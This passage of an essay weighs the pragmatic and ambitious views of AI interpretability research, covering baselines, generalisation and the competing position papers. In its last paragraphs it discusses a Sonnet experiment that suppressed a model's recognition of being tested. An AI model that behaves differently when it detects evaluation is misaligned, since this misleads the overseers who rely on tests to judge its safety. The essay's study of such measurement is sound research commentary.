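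The history of the thermometer partly supports the pragmatists, since Regnault made his instrument more reliable by setting theories of heat aside. Usefulness can also be evidence for a mechanism, if a wrong account of it would have been less useful. But a practical test needs a baseline as much as any other test does. If subtracting an arbitrary direction of the same size had also produced a rate of 8 per cent, the result would have had little to do with recognising tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts much of the pragmatic view but insists on such baselines.

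Researchers who take the pragmatic position mainly give up a reason to expect a tool to keep working in new conditions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging methods by a chosen score selects those that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of fully understanding networks, partly because knowing the mechanism helps when hypotheses are hard to tell apart from outside the network. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that the most important discoveries rarely have a use that anyone could have predicted.

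Nanda's team doesn't claim that the ambitious work should stop, and its approach seems right for anyone who must soon decide whether a model is safe to release. However, the subtraction in the Sonnet experiment only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, and it may also have changed other behaviour. The true rate in ordinary use could therefore be above or below 8 per cent. Researchers have little basis for saying which if they don't know how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its behaviour.
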